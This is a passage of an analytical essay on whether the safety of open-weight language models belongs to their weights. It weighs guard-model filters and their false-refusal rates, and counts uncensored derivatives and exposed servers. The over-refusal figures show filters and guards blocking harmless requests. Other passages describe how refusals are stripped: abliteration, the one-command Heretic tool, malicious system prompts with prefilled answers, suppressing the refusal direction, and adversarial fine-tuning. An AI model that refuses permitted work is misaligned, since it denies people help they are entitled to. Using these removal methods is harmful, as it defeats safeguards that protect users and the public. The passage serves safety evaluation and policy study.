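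The in-house test gives some indication of how often the filter blocks acceptable answers. On ordinary questions, the filter reduced R1's unsafe answers by 16.7 percentage points but increased rejections by 21.7. The other 5 points seem to be answers that the judge would have classed as safe, which would mean the filter blocked roughly one acceptable answer for every three unsafe ones. All the questions are on sensitive topics, so the test doesn't show how often the filter blocks everyday requests.

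DeepSeek advises developers who offer R1 as a service to add a similar risk control system and adapt the safety standards to their own needs. Copying DeepSeek's system exactly means running V3, which has 671 billion parameters, alongside R1. That may be practical for a company that already hosts R1, but is hardly practical for someone running a small derivative on a laptop. Guard models are an alternative that needs less compute.

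### What Llama Guard adds and what it costs

Meta measured the effect of Llama Guard 3 on the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. The guard is a fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model. For each set-up, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the change in violations (harmful answers) and false refusals (refusals of harmless requests). This table shows the results for five of the eight languages.

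| Language | Checking requests: violations / false refusals | Checking answers: violations / false refusals | Checking both: violations / false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −76% / +95% | −75% / +25% | −86% / +102% |
| German | −57% / +32% | −60% / +14% | −77% / +37% |
| Hindi | −54% / +60% | −54% / +14% | −71% / +62% |
| Thai | −43% / +37% | −39% / +8% | −51% / +39% |
| Italian | −34% / +27% | −34% / +5% | −48% / +29% |

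These changes are all relative to the unfiltered model. If that model answered 5 percent of harmful English requests and wrongly refused 3 percent of harmless ones, checking both requests and answers would lower the first rate to about 0.7 percent and raise the second to about 6 percent. Across the eight languages, checking both reduced violations by 65 percent on average.

The most useful result for a host may be that, in English, checking only the answers stopped as many violations as checking only the requests, with about a quarter as many extra false refusals. A question about poisons can look dangerous even when the answer is harmless, so checking the answer probably leads to fewer mistakes of this kind. Adding the request check to the answer check removed another 11 percent of the original violations, but raised the increase in false refusals from 25 to 102 percent.

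The effect also varied by type of harm. With both checks in English, violations fell by 100 percent for defamation and elections, 80 percent for violent crimes, and about 60 percent for privacy and child sexual exploitation. Many of these percentages match simple fractions, such as four-fifths or three-fifths, which suggests that some categories had few violations even without the checks.

Meta's model card *Llama-Guard-3-8B* recommends deploying the guard with Llama 3.1, but warns that it might increase refusals of harmless prompts. On Meta's internal English test, the guard wrongly flagged 4.0 percent of harmless answers, half as many as Llama Guard 2. Even a rate that low can double false refusals. If a chat model wrongly refuses only 3 percent of harmless requests, a guard that blocks another 3 percent doubles the total.

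A newer guard isn't necessarily better for every host. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested guard models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, using material that native speakers wrote or corrected for those seven. On the general set of requests, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 9 percent of harmless English requests, down from 12 percent for Llama Guard 3. But the rate rose from 11 to 45 percent in Tamil and from 11 to 36 percent in Burmese. A host who upgraded the guard and kept the same chat model could make the service much less useful to Tamil speakers without noticing any problem in English.

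Some of the mistakes came from a lack of local knowledge. Llama Guard 3 flagged a request for a newsletter telling people in Myanmar that they may touch Buddhist monks without permission, although the annotators considered the request safe. It also passed a request to explain how to violate the country's alms-giving traditions, which the annotators considered harmful.

The guard's threshold matters as well. Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 best balanced catching harm against avoiding false alarms when it flagged anything scoring above roughly 0.1. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it let too much through. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that compared guard models in partnership with NVIDIA, says no single guard is best. The choice depends on how much a missed harmful request harms a product compared with a wrongly blocked one, and on how much delay and expense the host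 can accept. "Tested with a guard model" therefore doesn't fully describe a deployment context unless it includes the guard's version, threshold and categories.

### Would a perfect guard be enough?

Tasawong and colleagues also put Llama Guard 3 in front of two chat models and compared it with a hypothetical perfect guard that used the correct label for each request or answer. They tested three set-ups. The first blocked flagged requests and returned a fixed refusal. The second let the model answer flagged requests, but with a cautionary system prompt. The third combined that prompt with a step that rewrites harmful answers.

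In the next table, the first figure in each pair is the share of responses that were safe, and the second is the share that weren't refusals.

| Set-up | Gemma 3 27B: safe / not refused (%) | Llama 3.1 70B: safe / not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 91.5 / 79.2 | 85.4 / 81.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, block | 96.8 / 61.8 | 95.0 / 61.6 |
| Perfect guard, block | 97.4 / 54.6 | 95.6 / 54.3 |
| Llama Guard 3, warn | 94.7 / 69.3 | 91.4 / 69.0 |
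| Llama Guard 3, warn and rewrite | 95.2 / 69.3 | 93.4 / 68.4 |
| Perfect guard, warn and rewrite | 99.7 / 68.8 | 98.0 / 69.0 |

Blocking with Llama Guard 3 made Llama's responses almost 10 points safer, while the share of responses that weren't refusals fell by 20 points. This fall isn't evidence of over-refusal, because the test includes harmful requests. The share fell by 27 points with the perfect guard, which never blocks a harmless request. Tasawong and colleagues count this as a loss because they think a model can often give a safe and useful answer to a harmful request, for instance by explaining the risks. A host who is happy to refuse such requests wouldn't count it as a loss.

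Blocking every harmful request still left 2.6 percent of Gemma's responses and 4.4 percent of Llama's unsafe. The judge may have mislabeled some of these, but a model can also give a harmful answer to a harmless request, which a filter on requests can't stop. In a separate analysis, the real guard, Llama Guard 3, classed both the request and the answer as safe in a quarter of the cases where both were harmful.

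The safety figures may be too high. In their main tests of chat models, Tasawong and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to judge the general part of the benchmark. If they did the same here, Llama Guard 3 both filtered and judged the answers in that part, so any harmful answer it tended to miss as a filter would also have counted as safe.

As with R1 and V3, blocking made the two chat models look more alike. Gemma was 6.1 points safer than Llama with no guard, 3.3 points safer when Llama Guard 3 only added a warning, and 1.8 points safer when it blocked. This makes sense because a block works the same way whatever the chat model would have answered, while a warning leaves the refusal to the model's weights. A derivative that had lost its parent's response to safety prompts would therefore benefit less from a warning.

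### What AILuminate's two categories can separate

Developers report most of these results about their own products. MLCommons tests models from many vendors, and its AILuminate benchmark grades bare models and AI systems separately. Comparing the two grades should in principle show how much safety a filter adds to a given set of weights.

The closest comparisons with and without added moderation in the English results come from two Mistral models, Mistral Large 24.11 and the smaller Ministral 8B. MLCommons graded both "Fair" when it used them through Mistral's API, and "Good" when it added output moderation. "Fair" means 1.5 to 3 times as many violations as a reference system, and "Good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times as many. Moderation could therefore have removed anything from a small share of the violations to about five-sixths of them.

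The unmoderated grades may not describe the weights alone, either. An earlier version of the list used four labels instead of two categories, and MLCommons defined one of them, "API", as one or more models "and/or other mitigations" accessed through an API. According to Azure AI's *Mistral Large (2407)* page, Azure passes prompts and answers through its own content filter by default, so the same Mistral weights could earn different grades through two companies' APIs.

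In a trial Chinese version of the benchmark, MLCommons graded both AI systems "Very Good", but only one of 13 bare models. We would expect this if filters help, but the two systems may instead have had safer weights. MLCommons withheld the names, so readers can't tell whether either system contains one of the 13 models.

AILuminate also bases its grades only on violations. A system that refused every request would presumably be graded "Excellent", and a filter that blocks many harmless requests doesn't lower the grade. Someone choosing between the moderated and unmoderated versions of Mistral Large would also need the false refusal rate of each. Meta published that comparison for Llama Guard.

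## In what contexts do derivative models actually run, and should hostile ones count?

A tester can run a derivative with or without a guard model, but the average over contexts in use depends on how often real hosts do each. This is hard to find out for downloaded models because developers can't monitor copies on other people's computers. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) say that one of the main reasons these models' risks are hard to manage is the difficulty of tracking how people spread and use them. Most of the available evidence comes from Hugging Face, where people publish derivatives, and from servers whose owners have left them open to the internet.

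### What Hugging Face records

The crawl behind *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026, including image models and other kinds as well as language models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) lists the fields the site provides for each model, such as its name, creation date, task, likes and downloads. None of these fields shows which system prompt or filter people use when they run the model.

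The chat template file normally ships with the weights, so researchers could compare these files to see how many derivatives keep their parent's template. But a host can replace the template after downloading the model, so the files only show what publishers supply.

Download counts are a rough guide to popularity. Hugging Face publishes them for the past 30 days, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). The paper's data cover only models that were still public when the researchers collected them, so deleted models are missing, which can matter for derivatives without safeguards. For example, an account with 936 repackaged "uncensored" models disappeared from the site after 10a Labs had counted them for *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026).

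Download counts also don't measure use. One download can supply a service with thousands of users, while an automated test might download the same file every night without anybody talking to the model. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks about 1,500 language models with more than 3 billion downloads, but adds a second measure of demand because downloads don't show which models people use.

### What a scan of open servers shows

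Internet scans give more direct evidence about some of the computers that run these models. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, normally accepts requests only from the same machine, but its owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, scanned for these exposed computers with Censys, a company that maps the internet. *Silent Brothers* reports that they found 175,108 in 130 countries over 293 days.

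At least 201 hosts, about 0.1 percent of the total, used a standard "uncensored" system prompt that explicitly removes safety guardrails. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because the scan captured only prompts that a host's API returned. The share among hosts with a visible prompt must be higher. A Reuters report republished by Carrier Management (2026) mentions hundreds of instances in which someone had explicitly removed the guardrails. The 201 cases in the SentinelLABS report are system prompts, which change the deployment context but not the weights, so the Reuters figure is probably not a count of modified models.

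The scan also suggests that most of these hosts run derivatives of some kind, even if nobody fine-tuned the models. Of the storage formats SentinelLABS saw, 72 percent were 4-bit and 19 percent were 16-bit. A 4-bit copy is a quantized version of the original. Casper and colleagues include quantization among the changes that can weaken a model's safety, so a vendor's test of the full-precision weights doesn't establish how safe the quantized copy is.

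Nearly half of the hosts also advertised that their models could call tools, such as other programs. A harmful request to one of these hosts could lead to actions as well as text, and ordinary chat refusal tests don't cover actions.

The sample is far from representative. It leaves out everyone who kept Ollama's default setting, as well as companies that put their models behind a login. It also can't show how many requests a host receives or what people ask. Some owners may run a filter in separate software that passes requests to Ollama, and the scan would miss that filter.

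Even the number of open hosts depends heavily on the method. Another investigation, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, identified 10,600 instances with high confidence. The researchers asked each one about its purpose and its prompt, and only 1,500 responded to at least one question. The figure of 175,108 is much larger partly because it includes every host seen over 293 days, and 36 percent of those hosts appeared only once. The scan may also have counted some computers more than once, because home internet addresses can change.

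Evidence about filters is even scarcer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, reports that developers often struggle to find classifiers that meet their needs for behaviour, latency and performance. This difficulty is a plausible reason to go without a filter, but the report doesn't show how many hosts do. A survey of hosts would help, though people who removed a filter to serve harmful content would have little reason to answer it.

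### How many derivatives are deliberately uncensored?

Some people remove refusals from a model on purpose and publish the result. One popular method, abliteration, finds a refusal direction in the model's activations, much like the one Budathoki and colleagues measured. It then edits the weights, without further training, so that the model can no longer represent that direction. Other people fine-tune the model on data with the refusals taken out.

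Published counts of such models vary widely. 10a Labs, an AI security firm, searched Hugging Face by keyword. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) instead traced how models were related to each other and to their training data. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report carried by WYSU, gives a figure for abliterated models only.

| Source | Count | How they found the models | Main weakness |
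|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges | 55 keywords and the pages of 15 known producers, sorted by GPT-5 | No human check of the sorting; misses models that don't advertise what they are |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 models | Links among 17,104 models and their training data | Includes models that never had safeguards |
| WYSU | Over 6,000 in 2026, about 600 in 2024 | Listings on Hugging Face | Covers only one technique |

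Lin and colleagues' approach can catch models that a keyword search would miss. For example, one model's description didn't mention safeguards, but it listed a training dataset known to contain harmful content. Lin and colleagues tested a random sample of 84 models from their list, and all 84 were uncensored.

But they count any model without proper safeguards, and the most downloaded one on their list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, with over 19 million downloads. Its developer released this base model without moderation mechanisms, so it had no inherited refusals to lose and should be left out when the question is about inheritance. Leaving it out would change the download total far more than the model count.

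The models and copies that 10a Labs found make up less than half a percent of the repositories on Hugging Face, but their number is growing quickly. Producers published about 89 new originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, when a free tool called Heretic had reduced the work to a single command.

A model with "uncensored" in its name may still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested 20 modified models, which, according to 10a Labs, complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests.

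10a Labs also found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. A label such as GPT-5 doesn't show what people do with them, but the projects' descriptions give some idea. 10a Labs classed 25 percent as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. People also have legitimate reasons to run such models, and WYSU mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

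According to 10a Labs, the developers of the malicious cybersecurity tools configure them for harm through the prompts, connected tools and interface, without modifying the model any further. The same derivative can therefore run in both a general chatbot and a malware generator. Counting models would miss this difference, while counting applications would give a project with no users the same weight as a busy service.

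### How safe are ordinary public fine-tunes?

Most derivatives aren't advertised as uncensored, and the experiments described so far mostly used derivatives that the researchers had made themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, tested derivatives that other people had published. The paper is mainly about a method for repairing lost refusals, but it first measures how much of their refusal behavior the derivatives had lost.

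Han and Takahashi started with small language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters and chose the four with the most fine-tuned versions on Hugging Face, which had 2,688 derivatives in total. A keyword search of the descriptions reduced the list to 1,298, and a language model then checked whether each description explained the task, method, training data and any safety measures. From the better-documented models, they picked a varied selection by hand, keeping two of the four families.

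The result was a panel of nine Llama-3.2-1B models and another of five Qwen3-1.7B models. The Llama panel includes the parent and an earlier base version without refusal training, and the Qwen panel includes its parent, which leaves seven Llama derivatives and four Qwen derivatives.

The next table compares each derivative with its parent. Attack success figures are averages over five sets of harmful requests, including jailbreaks. The last column shows the change in how often the model refused harmless requests. A positive number is worse in both columns.

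| Derivative | Purpose | Change in attack success (points) | Change in false refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, trained with safety data | +14.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama: Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | +5.7 | +1.7 |
| Llama: code-instruct | Programming | +3.1 | −12.6 |
| Llama: CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | +2.0 | −10.3 |
| Llama: Abliterated | Removal of refusals | +1.9 | +2.0 |
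| Llama: APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| Llama: Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | −6.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen: Sushi-Coder | Programming | +13.5 | +9.0 |
| Qwen: hh_harmful | Following instructions, trained on harmful data | +2.7 | +18.6 |
| Qwen: DynaGuard | Guard model | −0.5 | +23.0 |
| Qwen: Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using tools | −18.5 | +29.7 |

Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for Llama, but this includes the base version. Without it, the seven derivatives lost an average of 3.1 points. The four Qwen derivatives were on average 0.7 points safer than their parent, but almost all of that gain came from the tool-using model. That model also refused many more harmless requests, so it may just refuse more of everything. In two further panels of larger models, the four Llama-3.1-8B derivatives gained an average of 1.4 points and the four Qwen3.5-27B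 derivatives lost an average of 2.3.

A derivative's description was a poor indicator of its safety. The Llama derivative that lost the most safety was trained on NVIDIA's content-safety data, while the one that became safer had no safety note.

Some of these results are hard to believe. The Abliterated model was made specifically to remove refusals, yet its attack success rate was only 1.9 points higher than its parent's. The removal may not have worked well, but there are two other likely explanations.

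Han and Takahashi ran every model with the same safety prompt, a system prompt with instructions to be helpful and honest and to refuse unsafe requests. This allows a fair comparison of weights within one deployment context, but the same derivatives could look much less safe without the prompt. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, such a prompt reduced the measured loss of safety from as much as 22 points to about 1. Han and Takahashi acknowledge that their figures don't estimate how each model behaves in its own chat template.

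The other explanation is the grading, in which three language models judged each answer and the majority decided. In a check of about 276,000 answers, all from models that had already received the repair, the judges were unanimous only 22.4 percent of the time, less than the 25 percent expected if each had chosen between two labels by coin toss. Some answers that opened with a refusal also counted as successful attacks. Han and Takahashi treat the size of their differences as directional only, which seems right. Differences of 2 or 3 points for a single model probably mean very little.

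The repair is a small addition to the weights, calculated once from the parent's activations, that can then be applied to any derivative in the family. One version reduced attack success by an average of 8.5 points in the Llama panel and 3.5 in the Qwen panel, while false refusals rose by about 2 points in each. Unlike a safety prompt, the repair would carry over to later copies if a publisher merged it into the weights. But the same grading problems apply, and using only one of the three judges could turn the gain into a loss.

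Han and Takahashi's choice of models also limits what their results can show about public derivatives in general. They favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, and they don't present their averages as estimates for all of Hugging Face.

### What should the average count?

Even with complete records of how people run derivatives, someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each derivative. The table below gives an invented example of three derivatives of the same parent, each run in a single context.

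| Invented derivative | Attack success | Downloads | All requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant with a filter | 2% | 1,000 | 950,000 | 500 |
| Hobby chatbot without a filter | 20% | 8,000 | 40,000 | 200 |
| Uncensored model | 90% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 300 |

The average attack success rate is 37 percent when all models are weighted equally and 25 percent when they are weighted by downloads. Weighting by total requests gives 3.6 percent, because nearly everybody uses the office assistant, mostly for harmless work. Weighting by harmful requests gives 32 percent. This is the figure that matters for total harm, because 320 of the 1,000 harmful requests got a harmful answer.

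None of the studies of where models run measured harmful requests. Hugging Face counts models and downloads, while SentinelLABS counted hosts and observations. Each observation is one instance of the scan finding a host running. The 13 percent of hosts with more than 100 observations accounted for nearly 76 percent of all observations. Weighting by observations would therefore favour servers that are always on, even if nobody uses them.

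The choice of what to count sometimes makes little difference. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common model families in the scan, in that order, whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, observations or days online. But the choice does matter for the applications that 10a Labs studied. Dolphin models appear in 499 of them and models from a producer called huihui-ai in only 109, but those 109 have 4,264 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. That is the most of any group and over a third of the total.

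When nobody knows how much weight each context deserves, separate results for each one can show whether the choice of weighting matters. If a derivative is no more than 2 points worse than its parent in every context tested, its average is also no more than 2 points worse under any weighting applied to both models.

### What happens when someone tries to remove the safeguards?

An average over users is a poor guide to the risk from a person determined to get harmful answers, because that person can look for the context in which the model is least safe. Three recent studies tried to measure what such a person could achieve. They cover different kinds of changes, only some of which leave the weights as they were.

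*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) comes closest to measuring the worst case across contexts. It covers three open-weight models, one with safety built into its pre-training, one with a "self-destructive" safeguard, and one with no special protection. The researchers used two types of attack that left the weights unchanged. One combined a malicious system prompt with a prefilled opening for the model's answer, and the other suppressed the refusal direction in the activations while the model ran. Harmful responses increased substantially, and safeguards designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning remained brittle.

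Developers who test only a model's resistance to fine-tuning can miss this problem, because an attacker does not need to retrain the model if a different system prompt is enough to make it unsafe.

The second type of attack also shows that the boundary between context and weights can separate two attacks that change the answers in much the same way. Software can remove the refusal direction from the activations each time the model runs, or someone can edit the weights once so that the model never produces it. Only the edit counts as making a derivative, so anyone who reports a maximum over contexts should say whether it includes changes to activations.

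Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, did change the weights. They removed refusals from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters, either by editing out the refusal direction or by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then compared each model before and after. Their measure combines willingness with knowledge:

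effective dangerous capability = (share of dangerous requests the model complies with) × (accuracy on a test of related knowledge)

The safety gap is the increase in this score when the safeguards are removed. In an invented example, removing refusals raises compliance from 10 to 90 percent in both a large and a small model. The large one answers 80 percent of the knowledge questions correctly, so its score rises from 8 to 72 percent, a gap of 64 points. The small one answers 40 percent correctly, so its score rises from 4 to 36 percent, a gap of 32 points. Removing equally effective refusals therefore increases the danger more in a more knowledgeable model. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap did grow with model size.

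The score is a rough proxy. The knowledge test is multiple choice, so a model with no relevant knowledge still gets some questions right by chance. The toolkit also takes the most likely letter as the model's answer, a method that Qi and colleagues found can hide knowledge. And multiplying two averages ignores the possibility that a model has the least knowledge about the requests it is most likely to answer.

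Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested what a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could do with the larger model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, with access to tools such as a web browser.

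On one biology test, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. After this training, it scored above the human expert baseline. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

OpenAI based its conclusion on comparing these results with what other models could already do. The modified gpt-oss performed worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, although the two were similar in external biology tests. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than the best open-weight models available. Wallace and colleagues didn't give those other models the same training, so they probably underestimated them, and gpt-oss probably added less risk than it appeared to. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They apply to the models of mid-2025, so a developer releasing a stronger model today would need a new comparison.

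The study also tested whether filtering knowledge out of the training data had helped. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues cite other experiments in which more thorough filtering worked, so this result is evidence only against OpenAI's version of the method.

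As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

### When should the worst case decide?

For rare and very severe harms, the decision to release the weights should usually depend on the worst case. Suppose 100,000 people use a derivative and ten of them want help with a biological weapon. If those ten can remove the refusals, it doesn't matter to them whether the model refuses 76 or 98 percent of harmful requests in an ordinary chat app. The help they can get depends on what the model knows and can do, and one success could outweigh all the harm from the other users. For the same reason, finding few hostile hosts in a scan is not reassuring.

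A commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point puts more emphasis on refusals. It describes capability as the upper limit of the threat, and how readily the model complies as the critical variable within that limit. It also argues that guardrails are the fairest basis for holding a model to account, since developers can test and improve them. This is convincing for a hosted model. For downloadable weights, capability matters more, because an attacker needs only minutes to change how readily the model complies.

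The worst case is much less useful for comparing a derivative with its parent. Suppose the parent answers 5 percent of harmful requests in an ordinary app and the derivative answers 40 percent, but both answer 98 percent once someone has removed their refusals. Their worst cases are the same, so by that measure the derivative has inherited all of its parent's safety, even though it answers harmful requests in the ordinary app eight times as often.

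Much everyday harm doesn't involve an attacker. Someone in a mental health crisis who asks a chatbot about self-harm is unlikely to have edited its weights and probably doesn't know which model it uses. Whoever built the app may have accidentally weakened the model's refusals by training it on harmless data. For harms like this, testers should use the same templates, prompts and filters as ordinary hosts. Judging a model only by its worst case would also give developers no credit for refusal training or a good default prompt, even though both can protect such users.

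Fraud and ordinary cybercrime fall somewhere in between. They involve more people than bioterrorism does, and many of those people have little technical skill, so a small obstacle may stop some of them. WYSU reports that a user on one cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic. A sensible test for these harms would include whatever an unskilled person can do to a model in an afternoon. 10a Labs notes that until late 2025, removing a model's refusals required some understanding of its internals. Now a user can remove them with one command or download a copy that someone else has already modified.

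## Does safety that needs a particular context belong to the weights?

A developer can object that tests with hostile users or missing filters hold a model to a standard it wasn't designed to meet. Meta writes in its model card for *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, an open-weight model from April 2025, that large language models are "not designed to be deployed in isolation". It wants developers to run them inside a larger system, with extra guardrails where needed. OpenAI gives similar advice in the gpt-oss model card. On this argument, the safety of the weights is the safety measured in the set-up the developer intended.

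### The vendors' case

One good reason to keep some safety measures out of the weights is that different hosts need different rules. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) separates model-level safety, which comes from training, from system-level safety, which includes the measures that depend most on the product. One of Meta's examples is a policy against helping with scams. A model that refuses to explain how a Ponzi scheme works complies with the policy but is less helpful, and a bank's fraud department would want the explanation. If Meta trained the strictest host's rules into the weights, every other host would get them too. Meta also warns that some measures taken early in development can harm both the performance and the safety of a model.

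But this argument supports adding guardrails, and it doesn't show that the weights deserve credit for what the guardrails do. If a model needs a filter to be safe, a test with the filter on measures the safety of the two together. Meta's wording fits this reading. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta writes that it evaluated "systems composed of Llama models and Llama Guard 3".

A vendor could make a more modest claim, that the weights are safe when people use them as directed. We accept claims like this about medicines and power tools. For open weights, though, the intended uses include making derivatives. The Llama 4 licence lets people modify the model, distribute the result and own their modifications. Meta also says in the model card that developers may fine-tune the model for languages beyond the 12 it supports and use its outputs to improve other models, including by distillation.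 OpenAI describes the gpt-oss models as customizable and released them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

The Llama 4 licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to display "Built with Llama", put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name and comply with Meta's use policy. The licence's own text does not require them to run Llama Guard or any other filter.

Meta can answer that it makes developers responsible for the rest. In the *Llama 2* technical report (2023), it had already asked them to do safety testing and tuning for their own applications, because its own tests had been in English and could not cover every scenario. That advice is sensible, but in giving it Meta concedes that its results may not hold elsewhere. OpenAI goes further, writing that tests of open weights should ideally reflect the range of ways other people can modify the model. OpenAI was writing about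 risk, but if the same principle applies to claims of safety, a good result with one prompt and one filter is only initial evidence.

### An intended context that keeps changing

The meaning of "as directed" also changes over time. For example, Meta dropped the default safety prompt for Llama 2-Chat. According to the README file in its *Llama 2* code, Meta recommended removing the prompt after user feedback, to reduce false refusals, but kept it as an example for people who wanted to experiment.

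Meta changed a default in a code repository, but the weights stayed the same. It is more natural to say that the weights were always safer with the prompt than without it, and that Meta changed which set-up it recommended, than to say that the weights became less safe. If safety in the intended context belonged to the weights, Meta's change would have made even the copies people had already downloaded less safe, which seems wrong because nobody had touched those files.

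Later Llama models show the same drift. In *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, the user yuchenlin reported that an update to the chat template had added a default system message with the model's knowledge cutoff and the current date. With such a template, the text around a request changes slightly every day. In pcuenq's Hugging Face thread *Update chat template*, a member of Meta's Llama organisation advised against any system prompt for Llama 3.2 unless the model uses tools.

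Meta also suggests a system prompt for Llama 4, but its purpose is nearly the opposite of the Llama 2 prompt's. Meta writes that a system prompt can reduce false refusals and "preachy" language. The suggested text, which Meta offers as a template for developers to customise, tells the model not to refuse prompts about political and social issues, and that it need not be respectful when a user asks for something rude. There's nothing wrong with trying to reduce false refusals, but a safety result obtained with either the Llama 2 default or the Llama 4 suggestion would count as "in the vendor's intended context".

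Even people who follow the model card may run a version of the model that Meta didn't test. Meta provides code for compressing Llama 4 Scout to 4 bits so that it fits on a single GPU, but ran all its reported evaluations on the 16-bit version.

A vendor can avoid most of these problems by naming the exact template, prompt, filter and precision in its safety claim. The claim then stays true when the default changes, but it is now about the weights combined with those settings.

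### Is safety a property of models at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer safety questions about a model alone. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might tell someone that a deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. The email is ordinary, and the harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. So the model can be made to refuse to write phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all, including marketing emails.

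They make similar arguments about two other harms. Most questions that a would-be bioterrorist asks are about general biology, so a model could avoid helping only by refusing all bioengineering questions. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. In both cases, the model could pass every refusal test and still help someone do harm.

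"Context" here includes who is asking and what they will do with the answer, as well as the deployment. Even full documentation of the template and filter wouldn't reveal the user's identity or intentions. But some requests are suspicious on their face, such as one for a program that steals saved passwords, and we can measure the share of them that the weights refuse in a given set-up. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this measure misses a lot of misuse. That is a reason to be modest about what refusal tests measure, but it doesn't show that refusals have nothing to do with the weights.

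Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument is weaker for other failures, such as bias and accidents. They also accept that some content, most clearly sexual material involving children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and that it is important to train models to refuse to produce it. Reproducing memorised copyrighted text is another exception to their claim.

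Narayanan and Kapoor had originally listed intimate images made without consent as an exception too. A reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person pictured has consented, so it can only refuse all intimate images. They agreed, but added that many developers consider this tradeoff worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any emails would be absurd. Their correction suggests that a refusal in the weights makes sense when the harmful requests resemble harmless ones that people can do without.

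By that standard, the answer for biology may have changed since 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information on pathogens was already online and that the hard part was the laboratory work. Developers now test whether models can help with that work. OpenAI found that every model it compared, including gpt-oss, scored above the average human baseline of 40 percent on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. The model still has no information about who is asking, but refusing is more valuable now because the help it withholds is more useful.

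Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or deployment context. O'Keefe thinks that choosing well takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either level are unhelpful. This seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of it, since they say that aligning models isn't useless. But O'Keefe's argument is that safety work on the model can be useful. A measure can be worth taking in the weights even if its effect depends on the system around them, so the argument doesn't settle whether to credit a test result to the weights.

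The underlying disagreement is about how many serious harms a model can recognise from what it sees. That number may be growing. A model that only writes the email for a fraud can't inspect the attachment, but an agent that also creates the attachment and sends both could notice the fraud. An attacker can still split the job between several sessions or models, so the agent's wider view helps mostly against careless attackers.

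Another approach is to supply the missing information. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checks on users, such as verifying their institution, because people can easily invent a story in a prompt. Anthropic similarly offers Fable to everyone and Mythos only to vetted users. These checks run on a server, so a downloaded copy of the weights can't perform them.

*Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, describes alignment as often dependent on context and preferences, and capability control as an attempt to set hard limits that hold even when someone tries to get around them. Developers can work on those limits through the training data, the weights or the surrounding system, and the paper recommends combining all three because each fails in its own way when used alone. Missing knowledge is a better candidate than a refusal for safety that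 belongs to the weights, because no system prompt can bring back what a model never learned. Qi and colleagues uncovered hidden biology knowledge by changing the format, which shows that developers have to check carefully that the knowledge is really missing.

### Tendencies that show only under some conditions

An object can have a property that shows only under certain conditions. A sugar cube is soluble even while it sits dry in a bowl. Philosophers call such properties dispositions, and a vendor could likewise say that the weights have a disposition to refuse harmful requests under a safety prompt.

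By the simplest definition, a thing has a disposition if it would give a certain response to a certain stimulus. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) discusses cases where this definition fails because the test changes the thing. An object might lack a disposition but gain it when the stimulus arrives, so it would respond even though it isn't disposed to now. Something similar happened with Fable 5, where flagged cybersecurity requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, so the test changed which weights produced the response.

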